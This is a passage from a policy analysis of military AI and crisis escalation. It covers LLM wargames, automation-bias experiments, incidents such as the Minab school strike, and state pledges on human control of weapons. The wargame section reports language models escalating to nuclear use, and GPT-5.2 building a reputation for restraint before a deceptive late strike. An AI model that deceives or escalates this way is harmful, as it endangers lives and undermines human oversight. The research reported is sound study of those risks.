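| How did it change the balance of forces? | A lead of two to four days in calling up reserves | Egypt lost about 300 aircraft in three hours | No change until the weapons fire |
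| What did that change make possible? | Much less than leaders expected | The capture of Sinai within days | Depends on how much of the rival's force is exposed |

Such a switch is easier to hide than any mobilization and can take effect at once. But it adds no ships or missiles, whereas calling up reserves multiplied the size of an army.

Secrecy also changes how fear develops. In 1914, each government could see some of what its rivals were doing, and each step provoked another. A change that rivals can't see can't set off that kind of chain, but it also leaves them with nothing to reassure them.

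For example, a government might put the chance that its rival is preparing an attack at 20 percent. If real preparations would be visible nine times out of ten and it sees none, it can lower its estimate to about 2 percent. If they would be visible only one time in ten, seeing none lowers the estimate only to about 18 percent. Sazonov feared a secret German mobilization for a few days. A government facing a rival's software could have the same fear throughout a crisis, even if the rival was peaceful.

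A hidden change can't show resolve either. Russia's partial mobilization convinced Bethmann that the threat was serious, and he had time to change course, though too little to succeed. A government that secretly switches its weapons to automatic fire takes on much of the risk of mobilizing without gaining any bargaining power. If it announces the switch, its rival may think it is bluffing.

Any modern plan that depends on disabling the enemy's networks or radars in the first minutes closely resembles the attack on Liège. Such a plan works only if the enemy hasn't prepared, so officers will press their government to begin before a crisis becomes obvious. Leaders may not learn how little time the plan gives them until they need to use it, much as Sazonov learned of the posters.

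### How earlier advantages faded

Striking first would have gained Israel less in 1973 than it had in 1967, because Egypt had built concrete shelters for its aircraft and surrounded its forces with antiaircraft missiles. The United States made similar changes to its nuclear forces during the Cold War, spreading its bombers over more bases, keeping some ready to take off within minutes, and putting missiles in hardened silos and submarines.

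In his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling called the premium on haste the greatest mischief that anyone could introduce into military forces. Dispersing and hardening forces reduces that premium. Better warning does too, unless a force has to act on the warning to survive.

The first-strike advantage in 1914 was mostly an illusion, so better information alone might have weakened belief in it. Van Evera argued that leaders who understood the strength of the defense could have let their rivals mobilize first without panic. Earlier wars had provided evidence of that strength, but the general staffs explained it away. Leaders who overestimate military AI could make a similar mistake, with even less evidence to correct them, because few wars have tested such systems on both sides.

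Shelters and dispersal work equally well whether a machine orders an attack in a second or a general staff plans it for months. Warning is less dependable against a hidden change in code. But physical protection is slow to build. Egypt needed several years to shelter its air force, while a software update that helps an attacker find exposed aircraft could be ready overnight.

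## Whether machines, and people relying on them, escalate

Most of the evidence about how automated forces would behave in a crisis comes from games and experiments. In some, machines control weapons or whole countries. Others measure how well people check a machine's advice, which is closer to how militaries use most AI today.

### A wargame with autonomous forces

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND ran a wargame in which players could choose how much their weapons did without human control. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players hadn't intended.

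Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their machines. This can make a threat more believable, but it also makes an accident more likely. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

A single game shows that such escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen. To measure the effect of speed, researchers would have to play the same crisis many times, slowing the machines or requiring human approval for their actions in some of the games.

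### Language models as national leaders

Language models make it much cheaper to run a wargame many times. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models run fictional countries. All five showed some tendency to escalate, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave an imagined crisis between the United States and China to language models and to 214 national security experts. The models tended to be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

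Those models are long obsolete. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer ones: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modeled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model went through three steps:

1. It assessed the crisis, its opponent and its own judgment.
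2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced a move and then chose one, which didn't have to match the announcement.

Both sides moved at the same time, each choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each option but showed the models only verbal descriptions. Nuclear alerts and posturing scored 125, using tactical nuclear weapons 450, threatening the enemy's homeland with nuclear attack 850, and all-out nuclear war 1,000.

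The game also included accidents. A nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 percent chance of turning into a more extreme one, and the opponent couldn't tell it was an accident. At 10 percent, a side that made ten such moves would have a 65 percent chance of at least one accident. Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games.

Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest move any of them made was to return to the starting positions, which they chose about 7 percent of the time.

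### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline and could run for up to 40 turns. In the other 12, the scenario set a deadline, and a model that was behind at that point lost. The table's win counts exclude games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Median score of its most extreme move | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
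| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | About 850 either way | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 175 without a deadline, 900 with one | Twice, both through accidents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | Varied widely | Once, by choice |

GPT-5.2 mostly held back while its opponents took territory in games without a deadline, but often struck late when there was one. In one game against Gemini, it spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint. On turn 18 it announced a nuclear-level move but made only a conventional one. On turn 19, with the deadline close, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes on military targets, and an accident turned them into all-out nuclear war.

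Luck could explain some of the change in who won. If deadlines made no difference, GPT-5.2's six wins would still be split this unevenly about 6 percent of the time. Chance is less likely to explain why it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, and Payne acknowledges that the games can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effect of those differences.

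These deadlines limited the number of turns left, not the time a model had to choose each move. The results are therefore more relevant to leaders who think an opportunity is closing, as in a preventive war, than to leaders who have only minutes to decide. On the last turn, a player who is losing gains nothing by waiting, and the opponent has no later turn in which to retaliate. Real wars don't end on a fixed turn, so a state that used nuclear weapons just before an ultimatum expired could still face retaliation the next day.

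### Threats that a machine would carry out

A threat is more believable if the person making it can't back out. Schwartz and Horowitz, in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), applied this idea to nuclear weapons. A leader who hands the launch decision to a machine gives up the chance to hesitate, so a rival may take the threat more seriously.

In survey experiments, British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public read about an imagined crisis in which Russia invades Estonia. Automated nuclear threats could be more credible than other nuclear threats, and could make respondents more willing to back down.

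Governments may therefore have a reason to remove a human gate even when speed doesn't matter. The threat would work only if the rival knew about the machine and believed that nobody would switch it off. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it couldn't have used the system to make such a threat.

People who answer a survey risk nothing by standing firm or giving way. Payne's games suggest that a believable threat can also make a crisis worse. Two copies of Claude that rated each other's threats as highly credible were using nuclear weapons by turn 4, and the game was over by turn 7. Across all the games, opponents de-escalated in response to nuclear-level moves only a quarter of the time. If two real governments both automated their threats, each would be counting on the other to give way, and neither could easily do so itself.

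### How far a game resembles a crisis

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that made the more extreme move gained territory, and the gain grew with the difference between the two moves. A lead of five points won the game. A model that made a concession would usually have lost ground, so the scoring may partly explain why no model made one.

The wording of the scenarios also had an influence. In every game about a rising and a declining power, the models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted. But Claude's notes show that it had been told in its instructions that the opportunity might not come again.

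No people played Payne's games, so they don't show whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules. Lamparth's experts were less aggressive than the models, and the players in the CSIS games looked for ways to slow the crisis down. But both groups played different games from Payne's.

The comparison between models is more informative because they all received the same instructions. In a scenario about fear of a first strike, Gemini deliberately started an all-out nuclear war by turn 4. Claude, playing against Gemini in the same scenario, reasoned that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and de-escalated. In a scenario about protecting an ally, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear alerts. A government that tested its AI adviser only against copies of itself could badly misjudge how a crisis with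 a rival's AI would develop.

Simulated crises are good at exposing problems like these before anyone relies on a system, such as a model whose restraint disappears under a deadline or whose advice changes after a small change in the instructions. They can't measure how likely a real leader is to start a war, because players know that nobody will die and don't have to face voters or allies afterward. Concern about American support held Golda Meir back from striking first in 1973, but a game includes such pressures only if its designers think of them.

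Payne suggests that language models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. But he warns against assuming that human restraint is reliable. Every nuclear crisis so far has ended without nuclear use, so nobody knows how leaders would behave under pressure that might break their restraint.

Payne points out that nobody proposes to let a language model order a nuclear strike. A model is much more likely to advise someone who has that authority, but neither Payne's games nor Rivera's include a person who decides whether to follow the model's advice.

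### People who check a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied automation bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while people who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much. This bias leveled off among those who knew the most. But very few participants were experts, and only 25 could answer both of the survey's factual questions about AI.

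Soldiers might do better because of their training, or worse because they are used to working fast with machines. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

After five practice rounds, each participant did ten more:

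1. They saw an aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether it was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail.
2. In most rounds, they then received advice from what the survey described as either an AI system or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random.
3. They learned whether this adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or was still going through it.
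4. They kept their first answer or changed it.

The time limit was close to the 9 to 15 seconds that a destroyer's captain had in the Red Sea. On the easier rounds, when the AI's advice was wrong, members of the public changed their answer to match it about 18 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent for the cadets.

The cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77 percent of the aircraft correctly during practice, compared with 52 percent for the public. The public did barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. But the figures of 18 and 8 percent already adjust for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, so the cadets' greater skill doesn't seem to explain the whole difference.

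The cadets also responded to the right information about the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been tested extensively, but whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference.

This is encouraging, but the cadets were students who volunteered for a survey, not officers in combat. The public had taken the test three years earlier, before AI tools became common. Because the researchers measured overtrust only in the easier rounds, the results don't show whether less time makes people trust a machine more.

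Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Targeting software often proposes a target first and then asks a person to approve it. Someone who hasn't yet formed an opinion has nothing to compare the proposal with, so officers using such software may accept more bad advice than the cadets did.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This probably exaggerates their distrust. The paper describes these as trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but the analysis seems to include many in which the AI agreed with an answer that was already correct, so there was nothing to change. With five easier rounds each, 236 cadets would have received AI advice about 524 times, whether or not it contradicted them, and the analysis covers 516 trials.

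Distrusting a machine can still be deadly. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

More accurate software won't necessarily make people better at checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a system is wrong 10 percent of the time and its operator catches nine in ten mistakes, so 1 percent of decisions are wrong. If engineers cut the system's error rate to 1 percent, but the operator relaxes and catches only half of the mistakes, 0.5 percent of decisions are wrong. The share of wrong decisions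 has halved, but the operator has become a much weaker safeguard against the remaining mistakes.

Sometimes the problem is the rules that operators follow. Keating cites reports that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying Hamas members that was wrong up to 10 percent of the time. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to review each target were probably incorrect. In their view, Israel's use of the system reflected how much uncertainty its commanders would accept. An operator who follows such rules exactly can approve a wrong target without any automation bias.

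### Petrov, the Chinese ship and the Minab school

Three real cases show what people caught, or failed to catch, when they had to judge information from a machine.

| | Soviet false alarm, 1983 | Chinese ship, 2026 | Minab school, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was wrong | A warning system showed five American missiles that didn't exist | An intelligence report put parts for nuclear weapons on the ship | Targeting data showed a school as part of a military base |
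| What people did | The watch officer reported a malfunction | An analyst passed the report on, and officials found the error shortly before the operation | They approved the strike |
| How long they had | Minutes | Probably hours or days | About a decade to correct the data |
| Whether speed was the cause | No, but it made the mistake harder to catch | Apparently not | Not directly, though the number of targets may have contributed |

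Stanislav Petrov called the radar stations and also reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. Petrov later recalled that 23 minutes passed before he could be sure that nothing was coming, most of the flight time of a missile from the United States. An alarm about missiles from a nearby submarine would have left him far less time.

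The Soviet launch procedure also had safeguards besides Petrov. A mistaken report from him would have made a decision to launch more likely, but it couldn't have triggered a launch by itself.

According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), four anonymous sources told CNN that during the war with Iran, American forces got ready to board a Chinese vessel in the Middle East because they believed its cargo included components for nuclear weapons. The incident became public on September 18, 2026. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) adds that an analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo. Military planes were already in the air when officials discovered that the report was entirely false. One of CNN's sources thought the incident had almost started a war.

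The analyst missed the error and somebody else caught it, but the published accounts don't explain how or mention any need to hurry. A cargo ship takes days to cross an ocean, which leaves time to ask where a claim about its cargo came from. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs crisis simulations at Stanford, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to feel confident and harder to see where the information came from.

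Keating sees the incident as an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but hard to confirm without knowing the chatbot's output or how the analyst checked it. It is also hard to know how China would have responded to a boarding. The incident does show the value of having several people between a report and an attack. If the military had automated the steps after the analyst's report, American forces might have boarded the ship before anyone noticed the mistake.

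On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, in an error that nobody caught. The local governor said the strike happened at around 10:45 a.m., about an hour after the bombing of Iran began, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Most reports put the death toll between 150 and 175, the majority of them children.

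The school had once been part of the military base next door. A New York Times analysis cited in Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) found that a fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Decoder reports that the US military also missed a note identifying the site as a school, and describes flaws in the databases that hold such information.

Accounts differ on how much AI was to blame for the Minab school strike. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) cites former military officials and others who blamed people. In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's internal investigation. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), Bloomberg attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite images and too much trust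 in AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, the Maven targeting system recommended the site. As of late October, the Pentagon hadn't published its findings, and AI's exact role remained unresolved.

These accounts can all be true. People may have left an old record uncorrected, software may have turned it into a recommendation, and an officer may then have approved it. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

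The school posed no immediate threat, so reaction time can't explain the mistake, and the attackers could review fixed targets before the war began. At ten minutes per target, one reviewer would need 167 hours to check the first day's 1,000 targets. A team of 20 would need a little over eight hours, and there would have been time for that before a planned attack.

The number of targets may still have mattered. If 1 percent of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, and reviewers accepted wrong ones as often as the West Point cadets did, about one bad strike would get through review. A military that plans to hit so many targets also has more reason to rely on software for work that analysts used to do. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a highly partisan newsletter article, reports that Bloomberg also blamed staffing cuts in its investigation.

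More time would not have helped if the reviewers had only rechecked the same outdated record. Petrov could call a radar station that didn't depend on the satellites. For Minab, a recent satellite photo or a public map might have provided a similar independent check. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to compare targets with services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine.

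The American response has relied partly on more automation. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that U.S. Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Keating reports that Palantir also changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. This review could catch a mistake like the one at Minab if it draws on newer or independent information, but checking the same database again would probably repeat the mistake.

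## Where states have kept human approval and where they have not

Governments have already had to decide how much delay they will accept for human approval, and their choices are better evidence than wargames. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States, China, Russia, Ukraine and Israel have not promised that a person will approve every conventional shot.

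### What the nuclear states have promised

The most detailed commitment is in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (France, the United Kingdom and the United States, 2022), a working paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three states promised "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. They also committed to keeping procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and consider their options in a crisis.

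That October, the Biden administration's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* repeated the idea, promising a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. This understanding is narrower because it covers the decision but not the information that leads to it.

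The American commitment has outlasted the administration that made it. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, Congress put a version of the commitment into the defense act for fiscal year 2025. In May 2026 the Trump administration told other NPT members that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases". Most of the other positions in the table come from the same fact sheet.

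| State | Public position | Does it cover more than the decision to launch? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The 2022 joint paper, reaffirmed in 2026 | Yes, it includes informing the decision |
| France and the United Kingdom | The 2022 joint paper, which France cited again in 2026 | Yes, in the same way |
| China | The 2024 understanding with Biden, and a 2025 white paper calling for human control of all relevant weapons | Not clearly |
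| Russia | Human judgment plays a "decisive role", with oversight by the top leadership (2026) | Not clearly |
| India | Decisions about nuclear weapons will stay under human control (2026) | No |
| Pakistan | Supports the principle and endorsed a 2024 summit document that uses the 2022 wording | Yes, through that document |
| Israel | No known pledge | No |
| North Korea | A 2022 law calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system | No pledge to extend |

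Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so its silence reveals little. North Korean law gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear forces, but orders a strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack puts the command system in danger. The law doesn't mention AI, and officers with standing orders could carry out the strike, which would make it a form of pre-delegation. North Korea also had good reason to publish the threat whether or not it had built a system to carry it out. Still, the state with perhaps the most reason to fear a disarming attack has made the most automatic threat, as we would expect from Horowitz's argument.

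On November 19, 2026, President Donald Trump and Xi reached an understanding on military AI that covers more than nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in a television interview the next day. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

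The broader promise would cover a Phalanx gun in automatic mode. A government could keep the narrower one by having a person order the start of a war and then letting software choose every target. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

### Warning and planning

Nobody has defined which actions are "critical" to informing a nuclear decision. Suppose software compares readings from several satellites, discards most of them as noise and shows an officer the rest. The officer can't judge the discarded readings, but a government could still claim that it had kept its promise because a person was involved.

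The promises therefore allow many uses of AI. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) found that all five nuclear states recognized by the NPT saw value in AI for detecting threats early and supporting decisions. All five also endorsed keeping humans in the loop, but it was unclear how far they meant the same thing by it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025), interprets the 2022 paper as implying some self-restraint in adopting AI, along with backup measures against accidental use.

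The American military already uses AI around the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped interpret large amounts of data. Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, worries that a president with little time might have to choose from a list of responses an algorithm had drawn up. The president would still make the decision, as American policy requires, but might never hear of options the algorithm left out.

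States have automated the steps after a launch decision for much longer. Horowitz describes an American system in which a person had to start the launch message, and machines then delivered the order to commanders in the field. Few people object to this, because the machines only speed up delivery and a person still decides whether to send the order.

The 2022 promise of enough time is harder for some states to keep than others. Britain and the United States both require human approval, but Britain can allow far more time for it. Britain relies entirely on submarines, so a prime minister could wait for the first explosions, and even for an investigation, before deciding how to respond. The United States also has hundreds of missiles in fixed silos, and a president who wanted to be able to use them before an attack destroyed them would have to decide within minutes. Ronald Reagan complained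 in his memoirs of having six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope".

According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear states had no active talks by the summer of 2026 on how to put the principle into practice. That may change. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments would begin talks on AI by November. *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Trump, Xi and Putin promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but made no new arms control agreement.

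### Two-person rules and locks on warheads

States accepted safeguards that slow the launch of their nuclear weapons long before anyone worried about AI. Under the *two-person rule*, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or able to launch one alone. In an American missile control center, two officers must turn their launch keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in a second control center must normally send the same command before the missiles will launch.

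A *permissive action link* is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a warhead without the right code. The United States adopted these locks largely because it had placed thousands of nuclear weapons in allied countries. In 1960, members of Congress who toured NATO bases found allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, with little more than a single American sentry to stop a pilot from taking off. In June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe.

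Political leaders wanted the locks because they feared losing control to an ally, a rebellious officer or a thief. The locks also added little delay, because headquarters could send the code with the launch order. A 30-second check takes less than 2 percent of a half-hour missile flight. A Phalanx gun crew with five seconds to stop a missile would not have time for the same check.

Commanders resisted locks when they thought an attack might keep the code from arriving. The US Navy operated its missile submarines for decades without needing a code from outside, and began requiring one only in the 1990s. Britain chose not to require one. A British submarine cut off from a destroyed government would follow a letter that the prime minister had written in advance and locked in a safe on board. Submarines are hard to destroy but can also be hard to reach, so secure forces don't always have the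 strictest locks.

The locks that the president ordered for American land-based missiles may have been useless for a time. Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the 1970s, later wrote that Strategic Air Command had quietly set the codes to eight zeros because it worried more about delay than about an unauthorized launch. The Air Force told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable or launch a missile.

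Even a working lock only establishes who gave the order. The two-person rule applies to everyone below the president, but the president can decide alone. If the president gave a hasty order because of a false alarm, it would pass every check. These safeguards are strong evidence that governments will accept some delay to keep control of their weapons, but weaker evidence that they will accept it to make better decisions.

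### American rules for conventional weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. A ship's captain can exercise that judgment by deciding when to put the Phalanx in automatic mode.

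Most of the directive's restrictions apply before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Developers have to test it under realistic conditions, including against an opponent who adapts. Senior officials also have to approve most weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, once before development and again before deployment. This review doesn't apply to supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attacks, provided they don't select people as targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

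The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 but kept its central rule. It also extended the exemption to supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. No law requires the directive's general standard, so a defense secretary could rewrite it without asking Congress.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI acceleration strategy that put much more weight on speed. In it, he told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Its projects included AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. The strategy didn't repeal Directive 3000.09, and a Pentagon contract OpenAI described publicly in February still cited the directive's 2023 version.

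The strategy also called for contracts that would let the military use AI for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Pentagon officials said they had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, but they wouldn't accept a supplier's limits. They may simply have objected to a company making military policy. Their position also left them free to drop human approval later, an option a government would want if it expected a rival to do so.

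On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command, which would give it the same rank as the headquarters that ran the war against Iran. According to Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), a four-star officer will lead the command, which is meant to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed services. The Pentagon had also asked for $74 billion for drones and defenses against them, as part of a plan to triple spending on autonomous warfare.

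Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, reports that the reason given for the new command was a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology, not slow human approval. Buying many more drones will still make human approval harder to keep. A military with 10,000 drones has to train and protect 10,000 operators if each drone needs its own. If one person supervises 20 drones, it needs only 500, but each operator will have less attention to give to any one attack.

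### China, Russia, Ukraine and Israel

China has called for a ban on autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover very few. In a 2022 working paper for United Nations talks, which have still produced no firm commitment according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), it listed five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

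- It is lethal.
- It operates without human intervention or control throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It can learn by itself and go beyond what people expect of it.

Under this definition, a weapon with a working off switch would be acceptable. In its 2025 white paper, China used broader language, saying that people should take "ultimate responsibility" and keep all relevant weapons under control. That could still mean a general approving a mission instead of an operator approving each shot.

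Russia also supports human control in general while rejecting more specific commitments. According to the Arms Control Association's summary of Russia's comment on a 2024 United Nations resolution, Russia called human control over AI weapons an important constraint and said that the person who decides to use force is responsible. But it opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that the phrase has no clear definition in international law. Its conduct in Ukraine may already be less cautious. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that could search for and choose targets by itself. Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons look dangerous, so its account isn't conclusive.

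Ukraine has automated the last part of many drone attacks because of jamming. An operator picks a target through the drone's camera, and software then steers the drone for the final few hundred meters, even if the radio link fails. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that this guidance could raise the success rate of attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Destroying ten vehicles would take about 67 drones at a 15 percent success rate and about 13 at 75 percent.

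These drones still need human approval to attack, but the operator is less able to change the decision afterward. If a child runs toward the target after the link fails, the operator can't call off the attack. Letting the drone choose a new target when it loses the first may need only a software change. Directive 3000.09 prohibits this for American weapons that are supposed to attack only targets selected by an operator.

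Israel's Harpy, an uncrewed aircraft that dates from around 1990, circles over an area, looks for radar signals and dives into their source. A person decides where and when to launch it, but nobody approves the particular radar it hits. Radars give off distinctive signals and may transmit only briefly, so an attacker that waits for approval can lose its chance. A later Israeli weapon, the Harop, has a camera and lets an operator choose the target and call off the attack. It can attack a wider range of targets, which makes human judgment more valuable.

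The Israeli military says it keeps human review for attacks on people. In a statement to The Guardian in 2024, it denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. Reports about Lavender, the target-identification system used in Gaza, describe a quite different practice, though the written rule and the accounts of how people followed it could both be accurate.

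Israel and Ukraine have endorsed the American-led Political Declaration on responsible military AI. It calls for careful testing and a way to switch off a system that misbehaves, but not for a person to approve each attack. Kimball notes that the 2023 draft repeated the promise of human control over nuclear decisions, but the current version does not.

### Approval that leaves time to judge

A military can require human approval and still give people no real chance to judge. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). For approval to mean much, the reviewer needs time, a source of information other than the software that made the recommendation, and the freedom to say no without getting into trouble for slowing the operation.

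One practical test of human approval is how often reviewers reject the system's recommendations. If Lavender was wrong 10 percent of the time, 1,000 recommendations would have included about 100 mistakes. A unit that rejected only five of the 1,000 would have let at least about 95 mistakes through, whatever its written rules. A very low rejection rate is a clear warning when a system is known to make many mistakes. A high rate wouldn't prove that the reviewers were good, since they might be rejecting the wrong targets.

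Adding reviewers can allow more time for each decision, but it doesn't work for every kind of judgment. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that under British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the military could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike might still anger an ally or turn a local population against the force. Several reviewers could each approve a reasonable strike on a bridge, unaware that together they were cutting off a city. Somebody has to consider the campaign as a whole, and that person has less time to do so when targets arrive faster.

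Summers argues that Western militaries can't keep their current standard of oversight while selecting targets at machine speed, and that they should decide in advance which judgments to leave to people. They could, for example, use software to approve routine strikes on tanks in open country and reserve their best officers for targets in cities. This would weaken human approval in some cases to make it more useful in others. It would also require a lot of trust in whichever person or program sorted the cases.

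### Which conditions go with a retained gate

The table compares what states have done with some of the pressures they face. Its entries are generalizations, and individual weapons differ.

| Decision | Likely cost of a mistake | Time available | Leaders' fear of losing control | What states have usually done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launching nuclear weapons | Millions of lives | Minutes, or much longer with secure forces | Very strong | Kept human approval and added locks |
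| Nuclear warning and planning | A bad launch decision | Minutes for warning, months for planning | Moderate | Kept people involved but used more AI |
| Bombing a fixed target | Up to hundreds of lives | Hours or days | Moderate | Kept approval, sometimes with little real review |
| Hitting a moving target with a drone | Usually a few lives | Seconds | Weak | Had a person choose the target and software finish the attack |
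| Stopping an incoming missile | Usually small, but large if the target is an airliner | Seconds | Weak in wartime | Approved automatic fire in advance |
| Blocking an attack on a computer network | Usually a temporary outage | Seconds or less | Weak | Automated many responses |

Nuclear launch is where errors would be most disastrous and where states most fear losing control, so this case alone can't establish which of the two matters more. The warhead locks suggest that control has mattered a great deal. Congress became alarmed when it saw how easily someone other than the president could use an American bomb. An accidental launch would have been just as deadly in earlier years, but politicians found the danger much harder to ignore when the bombs were on another government's aircraft.

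A state may keep human approval even when time is short. An American president might have only a few minutes to decide on a nuclear launch, but the United States has left the decision with the president. The strike on the school in Minab showed that approval can be careless even when there is plenty of time. Time pressure therefore explains automatic missile defense much better than it explains weak review of fixed targets.

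A secure ability to retaliate seems to affect how long a person has to decide more than whether a person decides at all. Pakistan's ability to retaliate is much less secure than that of the United States, yet both have endorsed the principle of human approval. A public endorsement is easy to make, however, and Pakistan could still have a secret arrangement for a war in which its leaders had died. The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system for that situation but apparently kept a person in the process.

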